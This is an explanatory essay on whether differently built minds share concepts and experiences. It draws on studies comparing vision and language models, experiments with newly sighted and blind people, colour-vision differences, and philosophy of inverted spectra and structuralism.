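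They first compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more visual tasks resembled one another more closely. They then compared vision models with language models trained only on text, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in the vision model, meaning the pictures that produced the most similar states in the model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then calculated the proportion of neighbours the two lists shared. With lists of ten, two shared neighbours would give a score of 0.2. They averaged the scores over all the pictures, so the result would be 1 if the lists always matched and 0 if they never overlapped.

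Language models that predicted text better had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose the world is a series of events, and each creature has exactly one code for each event. A network that learns to predict which events occur close together can end up with a measure of similarity that equals, apart from a constant,

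K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

P(a) is how often event a occurs, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near event b. Suppose a food bowl is in view 10 per cent of the time overall, but 60 per cent of the time when a cat has just appeared or is about to. The ratio of P(a | b) to P(a) is 6, and its natural logarithm is about 1.8. Recording the events in blob pairs instead of edges changes neither percentage, so it doesn't change the similarity. If both creatures learned in this way, they could end up with the same representational geometry even though the geometries of their early codes differed.

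Huh and colleagues point out that the argument strictly holds only when codes and events match one to one. An alien with pooled counts does not meet this condition, because it has one code for two kinds of moth. Touch can convey shape but not colour, and a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Systems with a narrow purpose may also find shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to make artificial systems behave like people, which could itself produce convergence. They found that more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the vision models, as we would expect if missing information explained part of the gap.

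### Closer neighbours, less agreement

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the original test was too coarse to show that two models shared a representation. It used only 1,024 pictures, so a picture's ten nearest neighbours might not be very similar to it, and two models could agree on those neighbours because nothing closer was available. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a car with another car seen from the same angle, while a language model might match the car's caption with one about the same make.

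They repeated the test with larger collections, using one vision model and one language model:

| Number of items to choose from | Agreement on the nearest neighbour | Agreement on the ten nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The lower scores are still far above chance, because two random lists of ten from 15 million items would almost never overlap. A larger collection doesn't automatically produce a low score, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same tests. When Koepke and colleagues set the length of each list to one per cent of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed roughly the same as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore agreed about broad groups of similar things, but not about which members of a group were most alike.

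Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, to see whether the upward trend had continued. On benchmarks of arithmetic, logic, science and general knowledge, the recent models did not become more like the vision model as their scores improved. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to predicting the next word.

Captions contain less information than pictures, so Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models improved with caption length only up to between 100 and 250 words. They compared this agreement with the agreement between two good vision models. It was 83 to 92 per cent as high on a measure that mostly reflects the broadest differences between images, but only 51 to 58 per cent as high on a measure that compares the order of all the distances. They conclude that both kinds of model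 represent fine detail consistently but organise it differently.

When they compared only images from the same category, agreement was 77 to 85 per cent of the level for vision models, well above the figure for the whole set. This result doesn't fit neatly with a division between shared coarse structure and unshared detail. The large drop in agreement about nearest neighbours is better evidence that the models differ in detail.

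### Differences as adaptations

Two minds can differ without either being mistaken. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that minds resemble each other to the extent that they developed under similar constraints, including their senses, bodies, goals and energy supply. An organism's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense, understand and act on. On this view, there is no single best representation of the world that all minds approach.

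Seeing more is not always better. Bosch and colleagues mention an estimate that we would need a brain about ten times larger to process our whole field of view as sharply as its centre. A blurred shape may be enough for an animal that has to run from predators, while a hunter may need sharper vision. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, and some moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass.

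Huh and colleagues could accept many of these examples, since they already allow that different sensors may provide different information. It is a greater problem for them when two systems receive the same information but use it differently. Bosch and colleagues give one such case, in which most vision networks with standard training rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, while people looking at the same pictures rely more on overall shape. The human and an alien that keeps its pairs with their places would be another, if their later concepts turned out to differ.

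The Umwelt hypothesis does not rule out universal concepts. Vision, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal that something solid is in the way, so perhaps every animal represents obstacles. Bosch and colleagues would explain this by a constraint that all the animals share. But their hypothesis would be hard to refute if, after seeing the results, we could always find a shared constraint to explain agreement or a differing one to explain disagreement. They propose to test it by training networks under a much wider range of conditions and seeing which ones form clusters. We would learn most if researchers predicted the clusters before comparing the networks.

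### Comparing pictures with captions in people

People also take in the world through both pictures and words. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen with similar scenes close together. In another session, at least a week before or after, the same people arranged 100 captions describing the photographs. Each caption was hidden behind an asterisk until the person selected it. In a third session, people arranged photographs hidden in the same way, to control for the need to remember the items.

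When the researchers averaged the distances across all the participants, the order of the 4,950 distances for pictures had a correlation of 0.781 with the order for captions. When they compared one person's arrangement of pictures with another's arrangement of captions, the average correlation was only 0.161. Averaging removes much of the inconsistency in individual arrangements, as well as real differences between people, so the higher figure reflects what the group had in common and isn't evidence that any two people organised the scenes in nearly the same way.

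The agreement also appeared in the first sessions, when each person had seen only one kind of material, so it did not depend on people remembering the pictures when they arranged the captions. Caption judgements from people who had not seen the photographs also helped to predict brain activity in eight other people as they looked at the photographs. The correlation with brain activity reached 0.353 for caption judgements and 0.363 for picture judgements, mainly in the middle and later stages of visual processing.

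This is good evidence that people can reach a similar organisation of scenes through sight or language. It is weaker evidence about the alien, because everyone in the experiment had human vision. A person who reads about a cat on a step can imagine seeing it. The photographs were also chosen to be as varied in meaning as possible. If Koepke and colleagues are right about small collections, we would expect more agreement on 100 very different scenes than on 100 pictures of cats.

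### Cats, foxes and starfish

Even when vision networks can identify objects, they often organise them differently from people. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

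The example comes from a larger study, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), which asked people to pick the odd one out of three pictures. Coarse questions used pictures from three broadly different categories, fine questions used pictures from within one category, and boundary questions used two pictures from one category and one from another. For each question, the researchers found the two pictures whose states in a network were closest and counted the third as the network's odd one out. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

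| Kind of question | Networks before extra training | Agreement among people | Networks after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | 89% | up to 93% |

Before the extra training, the networks did best on boundary questions, and some of them matched the usual human choice more often than individual people did. They did much worse on coarse questions, where the weakest network was hardly better than chance. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similarities in colour, texture or background.

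This need not contradict the finding of Koepke and colleagues that coarse structure is shared. They compared vision models with language models, while Muttenthaler and colleagues compared vision models with people. "Coarse" also means different things in the two studies. A list of the closest one per cent of pictures shows which things a system puts together, but not whether a lizard is closer to a dog or to a lettuce if none of them is on another's list.

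Muttenthaler and colleagues first trained one model to imitate human choices, using millions of existing answers to similar questions. This model then answered questions about a much larger set of pictures, and the other networks learned from its answers. The extra training made these networks more human-like and more similar to one another, and in 32 of 40 tests they got better at learning a category from a single example.

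People chose the categories in most of these tests, such as kinds of flower and bird, so the improvement shows that human-like organisation helps a system to learn human categories. The human way of organising objects might also capture something about the world that the networks had not learned, but the tests do not establish this. An alien learning to recognise velms might not benefit from human-like organisation.

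Two systems can also match human judgements at different stages of processing. According to *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, many kinds of network agree well with people about simple shapes. Agreement was highest in the last layer of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, but in the middle layers of some networks of a newer type that had learned from pictures paired with text. Similar judgements therefore don't show that two systems reach them by similar steps.

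### Networks as stand-ins for aliens

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes artificial networks as alien minds that are already here and that learn to recognise apples from raw photographs. But people took those photographs, usually of things that interested them and from the height of a human head. Bosch and colleagues point out that people also chose the tasks and named many of the categories, and that common network designs borrow ideas from the human brain. They conclude that nearly all the networks in these studies share a human-centred Umwelt.

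Many language models have never received an image, but they learned from text written mostly by people who could see. When someone writes that a kitten looks like its mother, the sentence reflects the writer's visual sense of similarity. If a language model and a vision model both represent kittens as similar to cats, they may have learned this in different ways, but human vision influenced both.

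The networks are especially poor stand-ins for an alien with different primitives. Huh and colleagues mention that oriented filters are common in the early layers of vision networks, and that these layers are easier to exchange between networks than later ones. Many vision networks therefore start from something like our own edges, so we cannot infer from their agreement with us at later stages whether a creature that started from blob pairs would agree too.

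The failures to converge are more informative than the successes. If systems that learned from human pictures and human text still organise details differently, we have little reason to expect an alien to match us in every detail. Their agreement about broad categories is harder to interpret, because it could come from the world or from the human influence on both kinds of data.

A closer test would be to train two networks of the same design on the same unlabelled video, recorded by a camera that no person had aimed. One network would receive the output of edge detectors, and the other the output of conjunction pairs with their places. Researchers could then compare the two networks' nearest neighbours among millions of images. If the networks agreed about as well as the pairs of vision models did, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62, the difference in primitives would have had little effect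 on the later organisation. If agreement fell to nearly zero, missing information could not explain it, because both networks would have received almost the same information in different forms.

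## What people who sense the world differently share

Nobody could run that experiment on people, but some people's senses already differ by more than edges differ from blob pairs. Someone born blind gets neither edges nor blobs from vision, and someone who lacks one kind of colour receptor cannot tell certain lights apart. Yet both can talk to their neighbours about cats and ripe tomatoes without obvious misunderstanding. They are the closest real cases to the alien, and researchers can test them in experiments.

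### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux sent a problem to the philosopher John Locke. Suppose a man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he then gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? Locke did not reply, but he printed a later version of the question in the 1694 edition of his *Essay*.

Molyneux thought that a man born blind who gained his sight could not tell a cube from a sphere just by looking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*. The man would know how a cube feels, but he would not yet have learned how something that feels that way must look. Locke agreed that the man could not name the shapes "with certainty" at first sight. George Berkeley went further in 1709 and denied that the ideas of sight and touch had anything in common. On his view, "square" is one word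 for two ideas that we have learned to connect. Leibniz thought the man could tell the shapes apart if he had time, because a cube has eight corners and a sphere has none, whether we see them or touch them.

The philosopher Gareth Evans later turned the problem into one about concepts by asking whether a person who can both see and feel squares has one concept SQUARE or two. He favoured one, because sight and touch both locate things in relation to the perceiver's own body, in the single space in which she acts. Someone who had learned SQUARE by touch would therefore have good reason to apply it to the first square she saw. Evans noticed that success in Molyneux's test would not prove that she had a single concept. An inborn link might make her imagine the feel of a square whenever she saw one, but she could still doubt that the seen and felt shapes were the same. He thought failure would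 be more informative, as long as she could see the shapes properly and had time to think.

Cohen and Matthen, in *What Was Molyneux's Question a Question About?*, separate four things that people in this debate tend to conflate: the experience of a globe, the general idea a person forms from it, the property it reveals, and the ability to recognise by sight what one knows by touch. They accuse Locke's side of inferring different ideas from different experiences, and Evans of inferring the same idea from the same property. Neither inference is safe, because a person forms a general idea of a globe by discarding details such as the coldness of one globe and the redness of another, and what remains may or may not still depend on one sense. A person may also have an idea without being able to apply it through a new sense. For example, a newly sighted man presumably has the idea of a bounded object,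 but he might be unsure which parts of the scene are bounded objects.

They also note that some small animals freeze when they see something dark and looming, but not when they see something that is only dark or only looming. The animal's idea of this two-part property may itself have no parts. The same may be true of the alien's concept EDGE. We can define an oriented edge as a row of blob pairs, but an alien that had learned to recognise edges wouldn't necessarily think of them that way.

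### Matching a felt shape to a seen one

Early reports from surgeons did not settle the matter. In 1728 William Cheselden described a boy who, when he first saw after an operation, thought everything he saw was touching his eyes. Berkeley took this as support for his view. Voltaire, Diderot and others thought the case was ambiguous, because a newly sighted person might need time to recover or some experience of touching what he saw.

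Richard Held and colleagues published the best-known modern test in 2011. Their five patients, aged 8 to 17, had been blind from birth because of cataracts or, in one case, cloudy corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes. Within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye, each patient saw or felt a shape like a toy building block and then had to pick it out from a pair. The researchers used large blocks on a plain white background so poor eyesight would matter less.

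Patients chose correctly 98 per cent of the time when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92 per cent when they saw both. But when they felt the sample and saw the pair, they scored only 58 per cent, and guessing would have given 50. Three of them took the last test again with new shapes, one after five days, one after a week and one after more than four months. Their scores rose to about 80 per cent without any training. Held and colleagues suggested that the patients had learned to connect simple features that both senses can detect, such as corners, edges and curved segments.

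This looks like a learned mapping between two representations, but the patients may not have seen the shapes properly. The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that a patient could match one seen block to another by a local feature, such as the number of lines, without seeing its overall shape. A study by Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues supports this worry. Newly sighted people who were asked to count the objects in pictures treated the shaded and bright sides of a ball as two things. They could detect changes in brightness but could not tell which ones marked the boundaries of objects, which are the only edges that can also be felt.

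Simpler shapes may not solve the problem. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* considers two remedies that Schwenkler proposed. Another critic had already attacked one, and the paper finds difficulties with the other. Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, argues that making the task visually easier may make it worse in another respect. A patient who felt four corners and then saw four could work out the answer, as Leibniz expected, without recognising the shape. Clarke thinks Molyneux's question is about recognition without such reasoning, and that tests like Held's cannot separate the two.

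Later cases suggest that the delay can be short. In *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2016) followed a Tibetan girl after doctors removed cataracts from both her eyes. She reached accurately for objects 24 minutes after first seeing. The next day she recognised by sight an object she had looked at while holding it, but not one she had only seen or only felt. On the third day she could recognise all three kinds of object by sight. Held's patients could match objects within each sense before they could match them across senses, but this girl gained both abilities together, which suggests that remembering the object may have been as much of an obstacle as connecting the senses. However, she was only one child, and by then she had spent two days looking at things in her hands.

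In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (2023), Maimon, Netzer and colleagues tested two boys born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each boy felt a wooden block inside an opaque bag, then tried to pick out the matching shape by sight. Both were right in nine trials out of ten, a score that guessing would match or beat only about one time in a hundred. But a third boy, blind from birth in only one eye, scored six out of ten. He had presumably been connecting sight with touch through his good eye all his life, so ten trials may be too few for a reliable measure. None of the three was seeing for the first time when tested, so their scores do not conflict with Held's.

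Other connections between the senses take longer. Senna, Andres and colleagues (2021) report in *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation* that people who gain sight late soon begin to combine vision and touch, but that those who learn to combine them as well as possible may need years to do so. Most sighted people feel that the made-up word "bouba" suits a rounded shape and "kiki" a spiky one. *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion* describes experiments in which neither blind people nor newly sighted people in the first few months after surgery showed this effect.

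Experiments on newborn animals avoid the problem of a visual system that has developed without light. *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (Versace, Freeland and Emmerson, 2024) reports an experiment on chicks hatched in darkness. Each chick spent at least 24 hours in the dark with either smooth cubes or cubes with protruding metal bolts. It was then placed in the light for the first time, with one cube of each kind behind mesh. Of 103 chicks, 72 approached a cube. Of the time they spent near either cube, those that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61 per cent near the smooth one, while those that had lived with bolted cubes spent 45 per cent there. The difference appeared within the first minute.

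The chicks cannot have learned the connection by seeing and touching things together. But smooth and bumpy cubes differ more obviously than many shapes do. Evans's warning also applies, since an inborn link between two separate representations would produce the same behaviour. The evidence from human infants is mixed. Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton reported in 1979 that month-old babies looked longer at a dummy like the one they had just held in their mouths, but Daphne Maurer and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no such effect.

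I think the evidence from the human patients favours a learned mapping, though not necessarily one between two concepts. A girl who learns what squares look like may be acquiring a new way to apply the concept SQUARE, which she already had. If so, her initial failure was one of recognition, and her concept stayed the same throughout. A defender of the reference view would describe Helen Keller's concept DOG in the same way, and the experiments give no reason to reject that description. They do count against the idea that a shared concept brings immediate recognition.

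### What blind people know about appearance

A person can tell by touch that something is a cube, but not that it is yellow. Locke imagined a blind man who learned to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that "yellow" meant their texture. The psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have spent years studying what blind people actually know.

Blind people know a good deal about seeing. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reviews earlier findings that young blind children understand that a person can look without seeing. Blind and sighted adults both treat staring as intense and prolonged but peeking as brief, and distinguish a flash from a glow. Blind adults also know that red is similar to orange and unlike blue. However, they are less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging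 how similar common objects are, even if they know, for example, that bananas are yellow.

Kim and colleagues gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print. Each person sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the proportion of each group that had put the two in the same pile, and then correlated the two groups' proportions. This procedure is much like Laakso and Cottrell's, but uses piles of cards instead of neurons. Kim and colleagues also compared each individual with the sighted group, and measured how briefly and consistently sighted people described their piles.

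| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people differed most on colour and clearly on texture, but the difference on shape was not statistically significant. Blind people did best on shape, which sighted people described at length and inconsistently. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to do best on colour, because sighted people can describe a pile's colour in a word or two, such as "white" or "black and white".

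Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from the kind of animal it is. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, whereas almost all the sighted participants knew hippos have bare skin. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear differs most in shape from the other two, 70 per cent of sighted people chose the wolf, but 63 per cent of blind people chose the gorilla. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily. More than half of the blind participants said sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while three quarters of the sighted participants said they have skin.

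*Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) offers a different explanation of the result for colour. If sighted people's ordinary language is a poor guide to the colours of animals, blind people may do badly on colour because they rarely have the chance to learn it. Polar bears are easy to describe as white, but people may not often say so. This weakens the argument against learning from descriptions, although it doesn't explain the results for hippos and gorillas.

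Blind and sighted people can make similar inferences about the colours of manufactured things. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Both groups expected more colours on objects that are more useful when colourful. The average correlation between a blind person's answers and those of a sighted reference group was 0.59, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people.

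Sighted and blind participants seemed to reach their answers in different ways. To explain an answer about fairy tale books, a sighted participant said, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant pointed out that the books are for children, and that colours attract a child's attention. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes a related finding by Bedny's group that people born blind understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour. Locke's blind man could not have explained this if he thought "yellow" was a texture.

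People acquired this knowledge through language and extended it by reasoning. Whether it amounts to a shared concept depends on which concept we mean. Blind and sighted people surely share GORILLA. Both groups use the word for the same animals, and in the same experiments they sorted animals by habitat in much the same way. If choosing the gorilla over the wolf showed that someone had a different concept, some sighted participants would not share GORILLA with the rest.

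YELLOW is a harder case. On the reference view, a blind person's concept can refer to yellow through the people she learned it from, as the alien's could refer to weavers through a human friend. Her concept also shares some of its structure with a sighted person's, since she knows which colours are alike. But she cannot apply it by looking, which is a large part of its role for sighted people. I think she shares the concept but lacks the usual way of applying it. Someone who thinks a colour concept just is an ability to recognise a colour would disagree, but would have to explain what she correctly believes when she believes that bananas are yellow.

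### Seeing fewer colours

Differences in colour vision are closer to the alien's situation, because both people can see. Most people have three kinds of cone, the cells in the eye that make colour vision possible, which respond best to long, middle and short wavelengths. Some people lack one kind. Suppose that one light produces responses of 5, 3 and 2 in the three kinds of cone, and another produces 5, 6 and 2. Someone without the middle kind receives 5 and 2 from both lights, so no later processing in her brain can distinguish them by colour. Similarly, the alien with pooled counts cannot tell carpenter moths from weaver moths.

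In some species of monkey, members of the same group often differ in how many kinds of cone they have. *Sensory Polymorphism and Behavior* (Tajima, 2015) describes a study of white-faced capuchins in which Amanda Melin and colleagues calculated how the monkeys' cones would respond to fruits and leaves in a tropical forest. They then trained a computer program to tell fruit from leaves using only these responses. The program identified about 75 per cent of the fruits when it used responses from three kinds of cone, and fewer than 30 per cent when it used responses from two. But monkeys with two kinds can be better at finding camouflaged insects, and researchers have not found that wild monkeys with three kinds are more successful overall.

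A person can share other people's colour concepts partly through sight and partly through what others tell her. People who confuse red with green still learn both words. They can know that ripe tomatoes are red, guess from brightness, or ask someone else. If they call an unfamiliar jumper red because a friend did, they are relying on what the friend sees and says. They can tell blue from yellow by sight, and they probably do so with a concept that they share with other people and apply in a similar way.

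It is difficult to compare what people with different colour vision perceive, because their eyes give them no common scale. One method alters a picture so that people with three kinds of cone cannot see the distinctions that others miss. Each set of colours that looks the same to the other observer is replaced by a single colour. The choice of that colour is partly arbitrary, because red, orange, yellow or green could each stand for a set that contains all four. The picture therefore shows which differences the other observer misses, but not how the scene looks to them. A picture of what an alien sees would have the same defect.

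Tajima proposes a comparison that does not need a common early code:

1. Choose one aspect of perception, such as salience, which is how strongly each part of an image attracts attention.
2. For each kind of observer, build a model that calculates this aspect from that observer's own early responses.
3. Find or create several images that the models predict will match in this respect for both observers, even if their early responses differ.
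4. Check the prediction by asking each observer how different these images seem from one another. The answers should agree.
5. Use the matched images as reference points for measuring how differently the two observers perceive a new image.

Tajima and Komine had already tried part of this with salience. Where their model predicted a larger difference between people with different colour vision, those people's judgements of what stood out tended to differ more. When the researchers altered the images to reduce the predicted difference, the judgements became more alike.

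For the human and the alien, the chosen aspect might be how easily each recognises a cat at a glance. The reference images could be one picture that both always call a cat and another that both call a cat half the time. If the human recognised a tabby on a patterned rug in 90 per cent of brief glimpses and the alien in 60 per cent, we could place the picture at a different point on the same scale for each, without matching edges to blob pairs. But the method compares only the aspect we choose. Tajima notes that the salience model leaves out memory and object recognition, and that two observers could agree about salience while their overall impressions of the colours differed. Functionalists face the same choice when they decide how finely to describe a role.

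### What the alien does not have

All these people have brains built on mostly the same plan, which the alien's brain does not share. A newly sighted child's brain may be ready to connect sight with touch before she has seen anything, which would explain why some patients learn so quickly. Someone who lacks one kind of cone still has the other two, and presumably has the same edge-detecting cells as everyone else. We have no reason to expect an alien brain to be prepared for our senses in this way.

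Blind people also share a language with sighted people, so a blind child who learns the word "gorilla" does not have to discover the category for herself. Hauptman and colleagues gave their questions about colours to a version of GPT-4 trained only on text, and its answers had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. The model has no senses and no human brain, so human language alone can produce a good deal of agreement. The agreement between blind and sighted people is therefore weak evidence that an alien would reach the same concepts before learning a human language.

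People's disagreements are easier to apply to the alien. People with similar brains, the same language and the same society still differ over whether a bear is shaped more like a gorilla or a wolf, apparently because only some of them have seen these animals. We should expect the alien to differ from us at least in such details about which animals are alike, unless its eyesight happens to make up for its different brain, language and society.

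Some animals can match shapes across senses without language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bees can recognise by sight a cube they know by touch, and bats can do the same with one they know by echolocation. A bee's brain is very different from ours, so this ability does not require a human brain. But these animals had ordinary experience of both senses, and each was matching two senses of its own, whereas the human and the alien would have to match two kinds of vision when no single creature has both.

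## Whether the two minds' experiences can be compared

No creature has both kinds of vision, so none can look at the cat in each way and tell us whether the two experiences are alike. We have to compare the experiences of two separate minds. If the human's concept CAT and the alien's pick out the same animals, have the same position among other concepts and play the same role, could seeing the cat on the step still be a different experience for the alien?

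### What we can learn about a bat

Nagel's 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* gives the best-known reason to doubt that the two minds' experiences can be compared. Nagel holds that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Most bats perceive their surroundings by making high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes. There is presumably something it is like to locate a moth this way, but we have no similar sense, and imagination is little help. Someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic learns at most what it would be like for them to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

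A scientist of any species could understand a physical description of the bat's brain. But Nagel thinks only creatures similar enough to bats could understand what the bat's experience is like, so a complete physical description could still leave that out.

Nagel's 1974 essay proposes an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that creatures unable to have them could understand. It suggests that the structure of perception would be the easiest part to describe, though the description would still leave something out. For example, a woman blind from birth learns little from hearing that red is like the sound of a trumpet, but she learns something from hearing that orange is more like red than like blue. In *Objective bat phenomenology*, Nagel says he thinks research on bats has produced results of this kind, and he calls it a serious misrepresentation to read him,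 as some do, as saying that we can know nothing about a bat's experience.

According to The Ethics Centre's *What is it like to be a bat*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett replies to Nagel that observation from outside could reveal the most important features of a bat's consciousness. Both philosophers could welcome experiments that test which patterns look alike to the alien, but they would disagree about how much remained unknown afterwards.

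### Inverted spectra

Two people's experiences might differ even if their judgements and behaviour matched perfectly. Locke imagined that violets gave one man the experience that marigolds gave another, and vice versa. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Block and Fodor used this idea to argue against functionalism in 1972. If two people's mental states could have the same functional roles while their experiences of a ripe tomato differed, an experience would be more than its functional role. The alien could then have mental states with all the same functional roles as ours and still see cats differently.

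For the difference to stay hidden, exchanging the colours must leave every judgement of similarity unchanged. If d(a, b) is how different the colours a and b look, and f is the exchange, then for every pair of colours

d(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b)

In philosophy, a quality space is an arrangement of experiences by similarity. The space is symmetrical if some exchange of colours, other than the one that leaves every colour where it is, satisfies this equation.

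Human colour space doesn't seem to be symmetrical. Exchanging each hue for its opposite turns yellow into blue, but the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. A person with inverted experience would therefore say that the most vivid blues were lighter. People can also distinguish more steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. The exchange would have to turn several bluish reds into one yellowish green, so the person would confuse some colours that other people can tell apart.

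The vision scientist Stephen Palmer suggested three exchanges that avoid the problem with light yellows. One reverses only red and green, another reverses blue with yellow and black with white, and the last reverses all three pairs. But other asymmetries remain. For example, dark yellow is brown, which looks quite unlike yellow, whereas dark blue still looks blue. These asymmetries make an inversion detectable in principle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* adds that the differences in behaviour might be too subtle for us to know whether one had occurred.

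Defenders of the argument don't need to rely on human colour vision. Sydney Shoemaker considers a creature that sees only black, white and grey, and Block considers creatures whose colour space is symmetrical. If functionalism is wrong about these creatures, it is wrong as a general theory. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that no possible quality space is symmetrical.

Smaller differences in colour experience probably exist. In a study of 50 people, the wavelength that each person saw as pure green, with no trace of blue or yellow, ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light that looks pure green to one person may therefore look bluish to another. We don't usually conclude that these people have different concepts of green, so sharing a concept doesn't seem to require having the same experience when applying it.

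On the Frege-Schlick view, it makes no sense to compare one person's experiences with another's, although a person can still compare her own experiences at different times. Shoemaker replies with the case of a person who wakes up to find that hot coals look blue and the sky looks red. If this could happen to her, he argues, someone else could have been like that from birth, and then the two people's experiences would differ. In a similar case, surgeons replace a woman's edge detectors with blob-pair detectors. Her report on the first morning would be useful evidence about the alien's experiences. But if cats looked normal to her a year later, we might not know whether her experience had changed back or she had forgotten how cats used to look.

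### Why the alien is not simply an inverted human

An inversion exchanges experiences but keeps the distances between them, whereas the alien's early code changes those distances. The six distances among the four patterns compared earlier have four different values in the edge-like code but only two in the code of conjunction pairs. No exchange of patterns could therefore make the codes match.

The codes also have different symmetries. If we reverse bright and dark, 1100 becomes 0011. In the edge-like code, this changes the sign of every difference between neighbouring places but preserves all the distances between patterns. A creature whose experience had this structure could have an inverted twin, much as Shoemaker suggests.

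The alien with conjunction pairs could not tell 1000 from 0100. Neither pattern activates any of its detectors, so the distance between them is 0. Inverting the brightness turns them into 0111 and 1011, which are a distance of 2 apart because four detectors respond differently. An alien with inverted brightness would therefore be easy to identify, since 1000 and 0100 would look different to it but the same to other aliens.

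If experience follows these codes, the alien's experience differs from ours in ways we can describe, such as which patterns look most alike. A hidden difference like the one Locke imagined would require the two creatures to have the same structure. They might have it at a later stage, where their brains represent cats and foxes, but even there, swapping experiences would go unnoticed only if the structure were symmetrical.

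### Experiences as positions in a space

Structuralists about experience doubt that two minds' experiences could differ if their structure is the same. In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) argue that science can identify an experience only by how it resembles and differs from other experiences. Seeing orange, for example, is about equally similar to seeing red and yellow, and less similar to seeing turquoise. They are sympathetic to the stronger claim that these relations make the experience what it is.

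They also hold that the structure of experience mirrors a structure in the brain. Several brain states may correspond to one experience, as long as the mapping preserves the relations. States built from edges and states built from blob pairs could therefore in principle produce the same experience. If the stronger claim is right, seeing a cat would be exactly the same for the human and the alien if all their visual experiences stood in the same relations.

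But if the spaces have different structures, all the experiences in them differ. Fink and colleagues call this phenomenal holism. They infer that people who confuse red with green also see blue and yellow differently from other people, because each colour depends on its place among all the others. By the same reasoning, an alien that confuses carpenters with weavers would also see cats differently from us.

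Fodor and Lepore made a similar point against holism about concepts, which seemed to imply that no two people share any concepts. Fink and colleagues reply that this doesn't count against holism about experience, since we should expect experiences to vary from person to person. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* proposes a weaker holism, in which researchers use relations to tell experiences apart without claiming that the relations determine what each one is like. The stronger version is not absurd, because the human and the alien can talk about cats without having identical experiences of them. But we can't tell from it whether their experiences differ a lot or a little.

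*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) defends another kind of structural view, based on integrated information theory. It identifies the distinctions and relations in an experience with causal distinctions and relations in the system that has it. On this view, if edge detection and blob-pair detection gave the relevant parts of the two brains different causal structures, the creatures would see the cat differently, even if they agreed about which things look alike.

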